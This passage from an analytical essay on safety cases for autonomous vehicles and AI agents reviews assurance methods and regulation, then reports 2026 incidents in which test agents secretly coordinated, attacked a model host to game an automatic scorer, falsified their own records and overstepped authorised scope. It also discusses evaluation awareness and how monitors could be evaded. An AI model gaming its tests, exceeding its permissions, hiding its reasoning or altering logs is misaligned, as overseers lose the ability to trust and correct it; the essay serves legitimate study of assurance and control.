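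3. Therefore, the software correctly predicts the path of every person on the road.

The second line states an assumption implicit in Uber's design. Once it is written down, almost any reader can supply the defeater, that people also cross elsewhere. A reader could then ask what the software does when it cannot tell whether an object is a person, a vehicle or a bicycle. The one-second suppression of braking is a defeater for the third claim, and the phone policy violations by 18 operators are a defeater for the fourth.

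The developer might answer the doubt about jaywalkers by pointing to the operator. But if operators use their phones, that answer fails. The developer then has to change the software or the supervision, or limit the main claim to people at crosswalks. The narrower claim might be true, but it would not justify driving through a city.

The software's designers could have learned what the trainers knew from such a case. But Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan at the time, so it is doubtful that anyone there would have pursued the defeaters.

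### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby presented a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They treat the informal argument in a safety case as an approximation to a deductively valid proof, in which the larger claim must follow if the smaller claims are true. A writer who has only crosswalk data must therefore state the premise about crosswalks instead of hiding the gap with a phrase such as "this strongly suggests".

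*Assurance 2.0* considers a belief justified when it is indefeasible, meaning that no new information would overturn it. In practice, this requires the thorough search for defeaters that Rushby called for in 2017. The paper relates confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters considered and dealt with. The case records them, so a later reviewer can see which doubts the developers examined and how they answered each one.

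Some doubts remain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to AI models, describes three categories from Bloomfield and Rushby and adds a fourth. The example of the car that yields can illustrate them:

- A deductiveness doubt is about whether the smaller claims really imply the larger one. The missing premise about crosswalks would raise such a doubt.
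- An evidential doubt is about the quality of the evidence, for example if most of the recorded crossings took place in daylight.
- An interior doubt is about a step that is logically valid but unsound where people will use the system. The argument about braking might rest on a premise that is true at 25 miles per hour and false at 45.
- A contextual doubt is about outside conditions that the developer doesn't control. In Tempe, the median had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath, which the city removed after the crash.

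Bloomfield and Rushby do not think one number can express confidence in a whole case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), to which they contributed, explains that they combine three perspectives: how well the logic and evidence support the claims, how well the case withstands defeaters, and which doubts are left. A single worst-case probability would also penalise detail because it falls with every uncertain claim added, as with the assumptions behind the pipeline vehicle's proof.

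Probabilities are more useful for weighing an individual piece of evidence, by asking how much better it fits the claim than the opposite. If C is the claim and E the evidence, this is the ratio

P(E | C) / P(E | not C).

If Uber's fleet had hit no pedestrians in its 50,000 trips, that record would be only weak evidence that the car yields to everyone. As an illustration with invented numbers, the probability of such a record might be 0.99 if the car yields to everyone and still 0.90 if it does not, because operators would take over in most emergencies. The ratio of the two probabilities is only 1.1, so someone who began with 50% confidence in the claim should end with about 52%.

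Suppose a dummy steps into the road away from a crosswalk 20 times on a closed track, and the car stops every time without help. If the probability of this result is 0.95 for a car that yields to everyone and 0.01 for one that does not, the ratio is 95, and confidence that the car yields to everyone rises from 50% to 99%. But a car might recognise the dummy and still fail to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle. If half of the faulty cars an assessor considers possible would fail only in situations that nobody staged, the probability that a faulty car passes all 20 trials is at least 0.5. The ratio then falls to 1.9 or less, and confidence reaches at most about 66%. Nobody has data on the share of faults that the tests would miss in this way.

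### How SACE and UL 4600 deal with unknown hazards

Researchers at the University of York have written a method specifically for autonomous systems, first published in 2022. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight stages, each with its own template for part of the safety case. It splits the main claim, that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life, into one claim about operation inside a defined domain and another about what happens outside it.

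Developers list the scenarios the system may meet inside the domain. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street, and that the missing ones may be hazardous. They want developers to reduce the number of missing scenarios by having experienced people with different backgrounds review the list and by comparing it with field data. They also tell developers to consider encounters unrelated to the system's task. The system has to be resilient enough to adapt safely to any scenarios still missing from the list.

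The level of detail matters too. An office robot's description of its surroundings might include walls and doors but not their materials, which matter because some sensors cannot detect a translucent door. A shuttle bus that drives among pedestrians may need separate entries for children and adults. By the same reasoning, an entry for "pedestrians" would have been too coarse for Tempe unless it also included where they might cross.

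For each decision, the developers compare the actual state of the world with what the system believes and with each action it could choose. For example, a robot might hit an object it has not detected, as the parking robot would hit the sleeping dog. This method can expose a dangerous false belief even if nobody predicted its cause, but the developers have to ask the right question. Uber's software tracked the woman from 5.6 seconds before the impact, so it would have passed if the question had been whether an object was on the road, but it would have failed if the question had been whether she was about to enter the car's path.

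Developers have to describe the conditions the system might encounter outside its domain, such as a drone being blown out to sea, and choose the least risky response. The guidance acknowledges that they can analyse only the aspects of those conditions "which can be imagined". It also requires them to show that the system can recognise the domain's boundary. One way is to leave a margin, so that a drone safe in winds of up to 15 kilometres per hour treats 12 as its limit. This works for something the drone can measure, but Uber's software had no comparable measurement for recognising an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian.

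Another possible response is to hand control to a person, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that a driver can take about 35 seconds to steer stably after taking over. In Tempe, the alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

SACE covers only the work before deployment. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation UL published in 2020, also covers what happens afterwards. Koopman led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. It contains long lists of hazards, conditions and common mistakes that developers have to consider, so that each team doesn't have to compile its own from scratch. A list with many contributors can include hazards that a single team would miss, but not hazards that none of the contributors thought of.

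For such hazards, UL 4600 relies largely on feedback. Developers choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold tied to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the developer has to investigate the claim, even if nobody was harmed. For the claim about supervision, Uber could have measured how long operators looked away from the road.

### Confirmation bias and missing hazards

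Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence for that conclusion and overlook evidence against it. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could be dangerous. An earlier example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a recently completed safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, and that their work suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

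Assurance 2.0 partly addresses this criticism by making the search for defeaters part of the method. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias and untreated hazards among the possible defeaters. But a biased team that has to decide whether bias has affected its own case may conclude that it has not. Software that checks the logic won't help if a hazard is missing from the premises.

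Independent reviewers can challenge a safety case more easily because they have less reason to defend it. SACE suggests independent review as one way to check the list of hazardous scenarios. The reviewers also need enough time and access, and the authority to delay a project. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave concluded that the adviser had approved the work when it should not have. Independent reviewers may also fail to imagine a hazard. In Tempe, they might well have asked about jaywalkers, but perhaps not about a pedestrian whose classification kept changing.

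Monitoring a system in service can reveal a false assumption that the safety argument's writers and reviewers did not question. About 23 minutes before the crash, on her first lap of the route, the Tempe operator looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same street. Uber's cameras recorded it, but the company had no system to detect it at the time. The equipment it installed later sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when an operator looks away for several seconds. If Uber had installed it earlier, a supervisor could have stopped the trip.

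Uber could also have counted how often the software reclassified an object. Repeated changes would have been a warning sign whether the object was a jaywalker, a fallen tree or an animal, so the engineers would not have needed to anticipate the woman with the bicycle. They would still have had to choose a threshold high enough to avoid an alarm at every hedge. They also had 50,000 trips to learn from, but a developer whose system meets a hazard only once may get no warning before the harm.

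The underwater vehicle's controller updated part of its own safety case, but people usually have to rewrite the argument to fix a missed assumption. If they only adjust a threshold until the alarms stop, monitoring also creates false confidence.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules made the safety case part of international regulation on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The forum adopted a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation that is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

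According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposed technical regulation would require a safety case, an organisation-wide safety management system, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Manufacturers would also have to monitor and report on their vehicles after deployment. Japan's representative explained, in a record of the negotiations published by GlobalAutoRegs, that the drafts relied more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests. An authority can therefore question an assumption that no standard test covers. It also needs staff who can find gaps in an argument that the manufacturer knows much better than they do.

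Neither text immediately binds every country. The UN Regulation could not take effect before the end of 2026, because countries have six months to object to it. A country that votes for the Global Technical Regulation must put it through its own rule-making process but may decide not to adopt it. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati, the international motoring federation's advocacy director, welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

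Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised self-driving vehicles to be able to travel safely and legally. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the details of the required evidence to later regulations. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, had recommended that developers submit a safety case when they apply for authorisation.

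In the United States, the NTSB responded to Tempe by asking NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from developers and to evaluate them. Such assessments were voluntary, and only 16 companies had submitted one by late 2019, when 62 held testing permits in California. A bill introduced in Congress, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would go further by creating a duty to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* lists the bill as still in committee and says that each version of a driving system would need a safety case before sale or import, under rules due by 30 September 2027.

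Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to the draft at a hearing. According to Smart Cities Dive, he called the requirements "problematic" because manufacturers would not routinely have to submit their safety cases to the Department of Transportation or NHTSA. A regulator could still ask to see one, but it might have no reason to until after a crash.

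## General-purpose AI agents in 2026

A driverless taxi has one job, and its operator can at least state the streets and weather in which it should drive. A general-purpose AI agent might book a flight in the morning and repair a company's software in the afternoon. Its main component is a language model, a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Developers connect the model to tools that let it run programs, search the web or send messages. The model chooses an action, receives the result, and repeats this until it judges the task finished.

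### Open-ended tasks and many copies

A general-purpose agent has no operational design domain comparable to a driverless taxi's. Its developer can limit its actions by restricting which tools and accounts it uses, but this doesn't limit the situations it will meet. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case covers deployment "in a given context". However, the developer of a general-purpose model has to write a safety case before customers have decided what to use the model for.

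Instructions in ordinary language also leave gaps. Someone who asks an agent to free up space on a server by deleting files nobody needs has not told it whether that includes the only copy of last year's accounts. A colleague would probably ask, but the agent may decide for itself. It then completes its own specification as it works, so engineers cannot verify its behaviour against that specification beforehand. Fisher and colleagues could prove properties of an agent's choices because the agent received a fixed list of yes-or-no signals, but no sensor can detect whether anyone needs a file.

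An agent on the internet can affect people unconnected to its user within seconds. Companies also run many copies of the same model at once. Like the cars in a fleet, these copies can all make the same mistake, but they may also find ways to work together. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would discover an unauthorised way to contact the others. A team that tests 100 agents one at a time has a 99% chance of never seeing this happen. If 20,000 agents run together, the chance that at least one discovers it is about 86%, and that agent can then tell the rest.

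### The incidents of July to September

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

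The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received tasks that an error had made impossible. They worked together on a general method of getting a passing score, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they reached their answers. False information explains only part of what happened, though, because their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. More than 50 agents joined the message board within hours of the first message. Testing an agent alone could not have revealed how it would respond to such an invitation.

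METR is more certain of the scale of the incident than of its details. The roughly 1,300 records of individual agents were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records they evaluated. Developers use the same kind of record to monitor agents and to investigate them afterwards, so an agent that can alter its records weakens both safeguards.

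More cases followed the one in July. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the underlying rate in those tests could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model reached the internet during training because of a configuration error. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

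In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, who alleges that the July attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has ruled on the allegation, and calculating an incident rate would also require the total number of runs.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether an agent would have done worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned correction addresses the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. These questions need answers even when a correction seems plausible, because Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company had tested and installed one.

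### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. For the reasoning, the card refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August. That report divides the argument into eight claims, including these:

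- Models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal.
- The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
- It is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has missed.
- If misalignment appears only in certain contexts, safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.

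Four grounds support the third claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic considers none of the four conclusive, and describes what they show in terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Weak grounds can together provide strong support if they are independent. If each alone would lower an assessor's probability of hidden misalignment from 50% to 20%, all four would lower it to 0.4%. But experience with earlier models presumably comes in part from similar tests, so a flaw in the tests could undermine two of the grounds at once. If all four shared a flaw, they might support the claim no better than one would.

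The last claim on the list is the most vulnerable to novel situations. It resembles the claim in the underwater vehicle's safety case that engineers had identified the relevant failure modes, and further tests of failures already identified cannot establish it. Anthropic acknowledges that the claim could be wrong in several ways. For example, capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, or models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

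The main evidence for Opus 5.5 itself is an automated audit of its behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model has the best scores of any to date and is much less likely than recent models to act outside its boundaries or do something hard to reverse. Anthropic had extended the tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, which makes the result more relevant to what happened in July. However, the result only compares Opus 5.5 with other models, and a company that wants to give the agent access to its accounts needs to know how often it will overstep there.

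A less favourable result came when Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards in its products. It refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. Outside evaluators, including METR, also examined the model before release. Their findings agreed with Anthropic's judgement of how far the model could automate AI research, which concerns its capabilities rather than misalignment.

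Three weeks before the release, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Justified confidence requires changing an assessment in response to such evidence. The change also means that the earlier assessment was stronger than the evidence warranted, and nobody outside the company can calculate from the two labels how much the assessment has changed.

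### OpenAI's safety cases for training

*Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why their most advanced models are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The company argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

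The guidelines describe what a developer should do, without making a case that any particular model is safe. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures: developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, keep records that agents cannot alter, monitor runs live, track how often a model recognises a test, and set a limit at which training stops. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. Managers responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This gives someone a personal reason to look for defeaters, which Uber's self-driving unit lacked. But the reviewers would still work for the company that wants to train the model, and the guidelines do not cover what happens when people use it.

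*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Only six weeks earlier, the company had described full safety cases as a distant goal, so its approval is evidence that a document passed internal review, but much weaker evidence that its argument is sound.

OpenAI has also given four outside organisations access to its models and staff. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

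- Training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- If they did, their reasoning would give it away.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will not have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions, so readers will at least know where they have to trust Apollo's judgement.

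### Models that recognise a test

Apollo's second claim faces an obstacle that the tests of cars and aircraft did not, because a language model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. Engineers programmed that deception, but a language model can learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it. If it does, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in use, because the two are not exchangeable. Morning images were poor evidence about afternoon ones for the same reason.

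Anthropic examines a model's internal activity during its behavioural audit for signs that the model is treating the situation as a test. A judge scores each record from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that treating the situation as a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share of records scoring 6 or more as 32% for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of how much this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

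The missing information matters more than the percentage. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test scenarios and recognises 36% of them as tests. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, all the misbehaviour occurs in the other 64%, where the rate is 1% divided by 0.64, or about 1.6%. An assessor could allow for an error of that size.

But that calculation assumes that the recognised scenarios are otherwise like the rest. Scenarios with high stakes and an obvious temptation may be easier to recognise as tests, because they are hard to stage convincingly. Suppose 360 of 1,000 scenarios are of this kind, and the model recognises all 360 and behaves perfectly in all 1,000. By the rule of three, the 640 ordinary scenarios support 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.5% of ordinary situations. They provide no direct evidence about high-stakes situations, and the 360 high-stakes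 scenarios show only how the model behaves when it has recognised a test.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If a model oversteps its limits even though it may have recognised the test, the developer has good reason to expect problems in use. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra therefore rests on firmer evidence than a decision to release a model that passed.

### Success half the time

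An accurate test result can still make a model seem more reliable than it is. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the software tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The best-known figure is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, but an 80% success rate only on tasks of 27 minutes. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the two figures were 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. So Claude was well ahead at 50% reliability and slightly behind at 80%. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, but their 80% figures still cannot be inferred from their 50% figures.

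Long tasks are difficult partly because errors accumulate. An agent that must get 20 independent steps right will succeed half the time if each step has a 96.6% chance of success. To succeed 99% of the time, it needs a 99.95% chance per step, which means making about one-seventieth as many errors.

METR fits a curve to its results, which in simplified form gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

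p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and b determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, h is 289 minutes, and the 80% figure implies that b is about 0.58. Extending the curve to 99% gives a task of about seven seconds, compared with about 45 seconds for the OpenAI model. Nobody should treat either number as a measurement, because both come almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. To establish 99% reliability, testers need a large number of tasks of the relevant kind, and those tasks must themselves contain far fewer faults than one in a hundred.

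A success rate also counts all failures the same, whether an agent that fails to free up space on the server leaves everything as it was or deletes the accounts. The rate doesn't reflect harm an agent causes while completing a task, either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass their test, and if their plan had worked, a scorer that checked only the answers would have recorded more successes.

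### Sifakis and the case for layers

Sifakis writes that today's agents "can provide only low-reliability services", such as reserving a restaurant table or summarising a document. These examples understate what agents can do. According to Anthropic, an early tester of Opus 5.5 used it to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. But programmers can test migrated code before anyone depends on it, and return to the old version if it fails. A long, difficult task like this may need less reliability than a short one whose result takes effect at once, such as changing a patient's dose.

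His argument rests on how people come to trust a system. Engineers can prove properties of traditional software and know its limits, whereas a language model's behaviour emerges from millions of learned parameters. He adds that technical standards for connecting agents let them communicate but do not settle what they should communicate or make their interactions reliable. In July, the agents communicated without a channel intended for them.

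Developers respond that no single part has to be that reliable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on monitoring and sandboxes (closed-off computer environments). Once a model has wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more. OpenAI concluded from the July attack that sandboxes alone are not enough, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

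There is some evidence that the layers help. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring, the alarm came more than 30 hours before the breach. But the system's designers already knew about that incident, and the recorded agents could not react to the monitoring. September's incident is better evidence because nobody staged it. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the model had already reached the internet, and an agent can take many actions in 18 minutes. No person supervised its decisions during that time, even though a monitor was running.

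Developers cannot just multiply the layers' failure rates, because the layers, like Butler and Finelli's separately written programs, may not fail independently. A model might both pass its alignment tests and evade the monitor by hiding its reasoning. Aviation engineers also want a monitor to be more trustworthy than the component it guards, but some of OpenAI's monitors are AI models that review another model's reasoning, and nobody has shown that they meet that standard.

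The layers can justify using an agent for work that people can check before it takes effect or undo afterwards. Sifakis's conclusion still holds for critical tasks, because developers would need to know how often all the layers fail together, at rates far lower than their tests can measure. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the company's proposal for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its model crossed a limit. At the first limit, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor the model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this. It would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify the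 figures OpenAI has published so far, which come from its own internal code.

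## Proposals for a foundation

Model checkers, monitors, hidden tests, mileage statistics and safety cases each come from a different community with its own terms and assumptions. Harel and colleagues proposed a common engineering foundation for autonomous systems, which they called autonomics. It would be public, controlled by its community of users, and would include methods, tools, worked examples and advice on choosing between designs. Their proposal concentrates on decision-making and has three parts: better ways to specify behaviour, better ways to analyse it, and a method for combining ordinary programs with machine learning.

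### Describing what a system should do

Even a simple goal can be hard to specify. Harel and colleagues imagine an employer who replaces a cleaner with a robot. The specification could list actions (where to sweep), things to remove (dust, hair), or results (how the floor should look afterwards). In each case, the employer would still have to specify whether the robot may unplug a lamp that is in its way, and how much risk of breaking a vase is acceptable.

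They propose ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of the objects, properties, actions and relations in a field, and languages for writing goals with them. The main benefit is that rules generalise. A rule about fragile objects would cover a new kind of vase without anyone adding it to a list, as long as the robot can recognise the vase as fragile. Developers in a new field could extend the vocabulary and share their additions.

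Goals also conflict. The proposal's main example is a vehicle that makes deliveries on a factory floor and in the yard outside. It might be carrying an urgent, expensive package that it can deliver on time only by taking a safety risk. Harel and colleagues suggest weights, priorities and negotiation between the components responsible for each goal, but they doubt that anyone can prescribe the right decision in advance.

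A small calculation supports their doubt. Suppose the delivery is worth $10,000, the designers count an injury as a $1 million loss, and hurrying adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of injury. The expected cost of hurrying is $1,000, so the vehicle hurries. If the designers instead give safety absolute priority over deliveries, the vehicle never makes one, because every trip carries some risk. The designers need a rule between these two that also covers situations they have not thought of.

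Some unwanted behaviour violates no stated goal. An autonomous vehicle might splash people when it drives through a puddle, or startle them by arriving silently beside them. Human observers notice such things, but nobody can watch millions of simulated trips. Harel and colleagues therefore want detectors that search recordings for patterns the specification does not require, allow or forbid. They admit that this seems impossible without some adequate specification of unexpected behaviour. A program could compare the vehicle's wheel tracks with those of human drivers and find that it always follows exactly the same path, but only if someone had decided to record wheel tracks.

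### Seeing what the system perceived

Suppose the delivery vehicle that faces two posts is 100 centimetres wide, the posts are 110 centimetres apart, and the vehicle passes through the middle. At least three explanations are possible:

- It detected both posts, measured the gap correctly and found that it would fit.
- It classified one post as a person and expected them to step aside.
- It detected only one post, kept 5 centimetres away from it, and missed the other by luck.

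A video of the test would look the same in all three cases. If the tester then moved the posts to 95 centimetres apart, the first vehicle would stop and the other two would hit a post. But the tester would have to think of that second test, whereas a record of what the vehicle perceived would expose the fault in the first test.

Harel and colleagues want test environments to report the state of the surroundings, the internal state of the system, and the system's perception of its surroundings, in terms engineers can understand. They also want to test one scenario thoroughly and then quickly extend the result to others with small physical differences. The record of the system's perception helps engineers judge whether the result extends, because a vehicle that correctly measured a gap of 110 centimetres will probably also measure one of 115 correctly, but a lucky pass doesn't support that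 inference.

The method requires a system with a readable description of its surroundings. Federal investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's software recorded how it classified the woman and where it expected her to go. A network trained to turn camera images directly into steering commands may have no separate list of objects to inspect.

### Dividing the work between programs and networks

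The third part of the proposal, hybrid design, partly addresses this. An engineer can write a rule that a vehicle must brake when it senses a stationary obstacle within a certain distance, and can find that rule again in the program. The rule has no obvious location in a network trained on examples of good and bad driving, but networks can handle images that nobody can describe by rules.

Harel and colleagues suggest that a network could read traffic signs while an ordinary program keeps the car below the speed limit. A program could also keep the car in a clean, well-marked lane, and a network could take over when sand covers the road. Another component must then decide whether the road is clean or sandy. If it overlooks the sand, the program will control the car on a road where its assumptions are false, even if it is correct for clean roads. In 2019, Harel and colleagues found a severe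 lack of guidance on such choices.

In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) proposed "relative verification" for hybrid systems, in which engineers verify the ordinary programs while assuming that the learned components are correct. They consider this the best kind of formal verification possible for such a system, and note that someone still has to define what "correct" means for a learned component, presumably as a probability.

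Suppose engineers prove that the delivery vehicle never hits anyone if its perception is correct, and tests show that its perception is correct in 99.9% of encounters with people. The chance of hitting someone is then at most 1 in 1,000 per encounter. In a yard with 200 encounters a day, that is up to one collision every five days on average. The actual rate might be far lower, since misperceiving a person does not always lead to a collision, but the proof cannot show that. The rate could also exceed this limit in a yard unlike the one in the tests.

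### Principles for a first encounter

A system may also need to respond well the first time it meets something new. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020), which shares some authors with the autonomics proposal, addresses this problem. It cites footage from the 2011 tsunami in Japan in which drivers turned round and fled. Some of them probably had not seen the wave and were reacting to the drivers ahead.

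The first design principle is to write general rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Engineers can write such a rule without predicting the event that will trigger it. Separate definitions specify which sensor data count as "not understood" and what "slow down" means for each machine. It may mean driving more slowly for a car on a highway and stopping at once for the factory vehicle.

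However, the effect of this rule depends mostly on how "not understood" is defined. If Uber's designers had counted repeated reclassification as a failure to understand, the rule would have slowed the car in Tempe. The rule would not trigger when a system is wrong but confident.

Marron and colleagues add several other principles:

- **Probing.** If an unknown object blocks the factory vehicle's route, the vehicle can compare its image with others online and nudge it gently to find out whether it is an empty box. This may require an arm or sensors that ordinary deliveries do not.
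- **Self-reflection.** A system should notice when an action has already failed, unlike a fly that keeps hitting the same window. In a 2015 robotics contest, a robot fell while stepping out of a vehicle that was apparently still moving. It might have avoided the fall by sensing that motion or its own shaking.
- **Mimicry.** A car in an empty lane beside a long queue should suspect that its lane is blocked, and join the queue.
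- **Help.** A system should be able to ask for help, and passers-by should be able to warn it even when it has not asked. If it is stranded without communications, a printed sticker could tell people whom to contact.
- **Responsibility.** A taxi that cannot finish a trip should find the passenger another way to travel instead of simply ending the ride.

The list comes from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a workshop for students. Marron and colleagues call it preliminary and report no experiments with it. They also do not rank the principles, which can conflict or fail together. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars stopped and asked for help, as two of the principles recommend, but so many did so at once that they blocked streets. Mimicry is risky when the vehicle ahead runs the same software and has made the same mistake.

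They also formally define an object, event or state as unexpected for a system if the system has no representation of the relevant concept, or if it cannot effectively connect what it encounters with its representation of that concept. Uber's software had no representation of pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, so the woman's crossing was unexpected in the first sense. The software had a category for pedestrians but never assigned her to it, so she was unexpected in the second sense.

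To reduce the damage, Marron and colleagues suggest that a system should record an object's properties even if it cannot name the object. In their example, a living thing counts as dangerous if it has big eyes, has big teeth or can crawl. A system that had never encountered a snake could then record that the animal crawls and keep its distance. A crawling baby would also count as dangerous, so developers would need to choose the properties with care. For a vehicle, a rule to avoid anything warm or moving would protect many animals that nobody had listed.

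### An agent built around its knowledge

Storing properties is useful only if the system consults them when it decides. Sifakis and Harel added a knowledge repository to the five functions of an autonomous agent and replaced self-adaptation with the management of that knowledge. They mention a report that a car's autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. An agent that checked its perceptions against stored facts about traffic lights could have ruled out one in the sky.

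In 2026, Sifakis organised a whole agent around such a knowledge base. The knowledge base contains the agent's goals, its abilities and authority, the physical limits and social rules it must respect, and the conditions it needs to keep working. A perception module updates the record of the outside world. A reactive module predicts how the surroundings may respond and plans the agent's next actions. A proactive module monitors the agent itself.

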